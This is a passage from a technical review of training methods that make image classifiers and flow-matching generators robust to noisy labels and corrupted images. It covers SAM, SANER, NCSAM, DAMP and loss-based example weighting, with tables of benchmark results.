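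Each update approximates this in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss and move the weights by ε = ρ · g/‖g‖, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Compute the gradient at w + ε, then apply it to the original weights w.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation. It is meant to guide training to a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, because networks in such regions tend to do better on new data.

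SAM also resists wrong labels, for reasons that seem to have little to do with flatness. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) found that test accuracy under label noise peaks in the middle of training, before the network settles into its final solution. They credited SAM with strengthening the gradients of correctly labelled examples, so that the network goes on learning from them for longer. In *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026) consider this explanation incomplete, because SAM also strengthens the gradients of mislabelled examples.

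Their answer concerns the balance between the two. Suppose a linear classifier separates horses from deer, and two pictures of horses have identical features but one is labelled "horse" and the other "deer". After early training, the classifier gives both a probability of 0.27 for deer. The table shows how strongly each picture pulls on the weights when ρ times the length of the feature vector is 1. The last row is a further calculation in the same model.

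| Update | Correctly labelled, towards "horse" | Mislabelled, towards "deer" | Net pull towards "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| SAM, separate ε for each picture | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| SAM, one ε for both pictures | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the second row, SAM temporarily makes each picture harder to classify by its own label. The mislabelled picture's pull is already near its maximum of 1, so the correctly labelled picture's pull grows more and the net pull towards the wrong label falls. Luong and colleagues prove this for the case where each picture has its own ε.

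Standard SAM computes one ε for the whole batch, which could matter, as the third row shows. The mislabelled picture dominates the shared gradient, so SAM shifts both pictures towards "horse". This weakens the correct picture's influence on the update, and the net result is worse than with ordinary training. The linear proof therefore cannot by itself explain why SAM works in deep networks. The calculation doesn't show that standard SAM fails, though, because real batches contain varied pictures that share only some features.

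The experiments are more convincing. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, SAM shrank between 35% and 45% of the gradient's elements in three types of network. When the researchers restored the ordinary values of only those elements, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with around 30% for SAM, and fitted the correct labels about equally well. They also report that the shrunken elements resemble the gradient from mislabelled examples, with a cosine similarity of up to about 0.7. This is weaker evidence, because mislabelled examples dominate the whole gradient late in training, so almost any large part of it might resemble their gradient.

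### Where SAM falls short

SAM slows the memorisation of noisy labels but does not prevent it. Luong and colleagues proposed SANER, which halves the gradient elements that SAM already shrinks and needs no extra computation. The table gives the best test accuracy a ResNet-18 reached at any epoch.

| Label noise | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, SANER | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
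| 50% symmetric | 88.8% | 90.6% | 61.2% | 66.3% |
| 50% asymmetric | 81.9% | 82.3% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 50% instance-dependent | 87.3% | 90.0% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| Human labels | 86.3% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 64.8% |

The gains nearly vanish under 50% asymmetric noise. If each affected class loses labels to a single other class, the wrong label is as common as the right one at that rate. SAM also did worse as networks became wider, because larger networks memorise more easily, while SANER did better. Adding Co-teaching to SAM lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.8% to 86.9% at 50% symmetric noise, so a second label-noise defence does not always help.

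Xu and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, trace SAM's weakness to its first step. Wrong labels bias the gradient g, so ε no longer points in the direction that would test flatness on correct labels. This is the same concern as in the last row of the two-horse table. The accuracies below are for symmetric noise. Xu and Pang copied them from an earlier paper and list them next to their own.

| Stated noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, NCSAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, NCSAM |
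|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.9% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 65.4% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| 40% | 70.3% | 79.7% | 92.7% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 70.6% |
| 60% | 48.5% | 67.2% | 89.0% | 31.5% | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| 80% | 28.9% | 76.9% | 79.6% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 39.0% |

NCSAM relabels pictures the network is unsure about with the network's second choice, measures the gradient that these false labels cause, and uses it to correct ε. It starts after 50 epochs of ordinary training.

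The comparison needs caution. SAM's CIFAR-10 accuracy is higher at 80% noise than at 60%, which suggests an error or an unstable run. NCSAM was trained with an augmentation that erases parts of images, which may not have been used for the copied results. The preprint still contains placeholder text. Xu and Pang ran SAM themselves on datasets with real label errors. There, NCSAM beat SAM by 2.4 points on photographs of easily confused animals, but by only about half a point on two larger datasets, one of food and one of clothing.

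Even so, plain SAM is only a partial defence. With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, Xu and Pang's SAM network scored 76.0%, while an earlier paper reported 95.1% for DivideMix. Luong and colleagues' scores are higher partly because they report the best epoch, before memorisation has fully reduced accuracy.

### Imitating corruption by changing the weights

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024), approach changes to the weights from the other fault. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an input of 0.5 has a weight of 2, and fog raises the input to 0.6. The product goes from 1.0 to 1.2. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 and keeping the input at 0.5 has the same effect. In general, for an input x and a change δ,

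w · (x + δ) = w · (1 + δ/x) · x.

Changing an input x by δ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 1 + δ/x. This fails when x is zero, as for a black pixel, because zero times any weight is still zero.

A method called DAMP multiplies every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. It splits each batch into parts and draws new random numbers for each part, so it needs only one gradient calculation per image, about as much computation as ordinary training.

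Trinh and colleagues prove that, for any corruption that changes pictures by a limited amount, there is a set of factors for which the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights is at least as large as the loss under that corruption. The theorem does not guarantee that random factors resemble those for fog or blur. Trinh and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that robustness to easily simulated changes carries over to others, citing Rusak and colleagues' success with Gaussian noise.

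The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to compare DAMP with training in which half the images had one particular corruption. The table gives errors divided by those of ordinary training, averaged over five runs, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Fog | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
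| On zoom blur | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| On impulse noise | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| On Gaussian noise | 1.40 | 0.42 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

DAMP reduced errors on all 15 corruption types, by between 3% and 20%, with almost no loss on clean images. Training on zoom blur was slightly better on average because it nearly halved errors on zoom blur, but it raised errors on clean images and fog. Training on Gaussian noise cut errors on that noise by more than half but raised errors on fog by half. The average includes clean images as well as the 15 corruption types, so it slightly understates the benefit on corrupted images.

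The gains are small, as they were in Yang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C. Multiplying the weights by random numbers also matters. When Trinh and colleagues added the random numbers instead, robustness was only slightly better than with ordinary training.

### Do the two kinds of weight change work alike?

SAM and DAMP are formally linked through Adaptive SAM, which looks for the worst small weight change as SAM does, but lets larger weights change more. Trinh and colleagues show that its update approximates training against the worst multiplicative factors, whereas DAMP uses random ones. Adaptive SAM resists wrong labels about as well as SAM. In Luong and colleagues' tests with 50% symmetric label noise, it scored 88.7% on CIFAR-10, against SAM's 88.8%, and 63.0% on CIFAR-100, against SAM's 61.2%.

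SAM and DAMP share a formula but work through different mechanisms. SAM's change to the weights depends on the recorded label, because it follows the direction that raises the loss on that label. Luong and colleagues' explanation relies on this dependence, since correct and wrong labels push the weights in opposite directions. DAMP's random factors don't depend on the label or the picture. They help because they disturb the signals inside the network in roughly the way a degraded input would, and they do this equally for a picture with a wrong label.

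DAMP's random factors might still slow memorisation by making it harder to fit any one image, as AugMix's varied images did alongside robust losses. Trinh and colleagues evaluated DAMP on altered test images and did not set out to test it with wrong labels. Training networks with SAM, adaptive SAM and DAMP on the same noisy labels, then testing them on CIFAR-10-C, would show whether robustness to label noise and robustness to corruption go together.

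### Two scores for flow matching

The most direct comparison of the two faults comes from image generation. Englesson and Azizpour, who had studied consistency losses for classifiers, made it with Mert Can Kurucu in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into pictures. For a training picture x₁ and a random starting point x₀, it defines a straight path

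x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

The network receives x(t), the time t and a class label, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. To generate a horse, the user starts from new random noise and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction the network predicts for the label "horse".

Unlike a classifier, this network receives the label and learns to produce the picture. A degraded training picture therefore gives it a wrong target, much as a wrong label does for a classifier.

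If corruption changes the training image by Δ, the point on the path moves by t · Δ and the velocity the network must predict changes by Δ. A wrong label leaves both unchanged, but the network learns them for the wrong class. The researchers built a separate score for each fault and turned both scores into weights between 0 and 1 for the training examples.

For corrupted images, the score is a running average of the example's loss. The method samples late times more often because the corrupted and clean paths are furthest apart then. After a quarter of training, it reduces the weight of examples whose score is above the 70th percentile, which is a soft form of small-loss selection.

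For wrong labels, the method computes the loss under the recorded label and subtracts the lowest loss under any other label. A clear picture of a horse labelled "deer" might have a loss of 0.6 as a deer and 0.5 as a horse, so its score is +0.1 and its weight drops to almost zero. A difficult picture of a horse with the right label might have a loss of 0.9 as a horse and 1.0 as anything else, so its score is −0.1 and it keeps nearly full weight, even though its loss is higher than the mislabelled picture's. The method therefore avoids the mistake small-loss selection makes, which is to discard difficult pictures that are correctly labelled. The comparison takes a lot of computation, so the researchers do it only twice during training, which adds about 7% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

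### What each score achieved

To test input corruption, the researchers added either Gaussian noise or black and white specks to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real clean ones, so a lower score is better.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Black and white specks |
|---|---|---|
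| On clean images | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| No defence | 73.17 | 64.73 |
| Absolute instead of squared error | 24.56 | 15.82 |
| DeepGUM, an outlier filter | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| Running-average loss score | 2.91 | 3.61 |

The new score nearly restored the quality of clean training, but DeepGUM, which also gives high-loss examples less weight, had already removed most of the damage. The table shows results for the better of two settings for how sharply the weight drops. With the other, the result on specks was 4.36, slightly worse than DeepGUM's.

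Wrong labels did a different kind of harm, because the generated images still looked real but often showed the wrong class. With 40% symmetric noise and no defence, overall FID rose only from 2.67 to 3.19. The researchers therefore also measured FID for each class, and trained a classifier on the generated images to test its accuracy on real ones.

| Training | Class-wise FID, 40% symmetric | Classifier accuracy, 40% symmetric | Class-wise FID, 40% asymmetric | Classifier accuracy, 40% asymmetric |
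|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.10 | 54.7% | 16.29 | 79.5% |
| DivideMix's loss-based weights | 31.20 | 55.1% | 16.24 | 79.4% |
| Label comparison, sharp weights | 16.90 | 89.4% | 16.46 | 92.8% |
| Label comparison, softer weights | 25.92 | 62.4% | 14.21 | 84.3% |

With clean labels, the class-wise FID was 11.42 and the classifier's accuracy was 93.8%. The label comparison recovered most of the accuracy under both kinds of noise, though no single setting was best on every measure. Sharp weights also slightly reduced realism, raising the overall FID to about 4.8. On a 50-class set of web images with natural label errors, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 54.1%.

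Weighting examples by loss alone did almost nothing for wrong labels on CIFAR-10, though it removed nearly all the damage from corrupted images. The DivideMix version only divided examples by loss and left out the steps that replace labels, so the full method might perform differently. The result still suggests that the score for corrupted images would not repair wrong labels in this setting. The label comparison would probably fail on corrupted images, because a grainy image can have a high loss under every label, which the subtraction cancels. The researchers did not test either score alone on the other problem.

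They combined the scores by multiplying the two weights, but only on artificial points in a plane. The data were ten classes arranged along spirals, with 20% of the points moved far away and 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The combined weights reduced the class-wise distance to the true distribution from 1.86 to 0.22 with 20% of labels flipped, and from 2.08 to 0.29 with 40%. The experiment compared the combination only with undefended training, so it doesn't show how much each score contributed.

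The theoretical case for two separate fixes is therefore strong, and the CIFAR-10 results support it indirectly. However, the researchers tested pixel noise but not blur or compression. A mildly blurred picture may have a low loss and keep its full weight, as Majidi and colleagues' blurred clothing images did.
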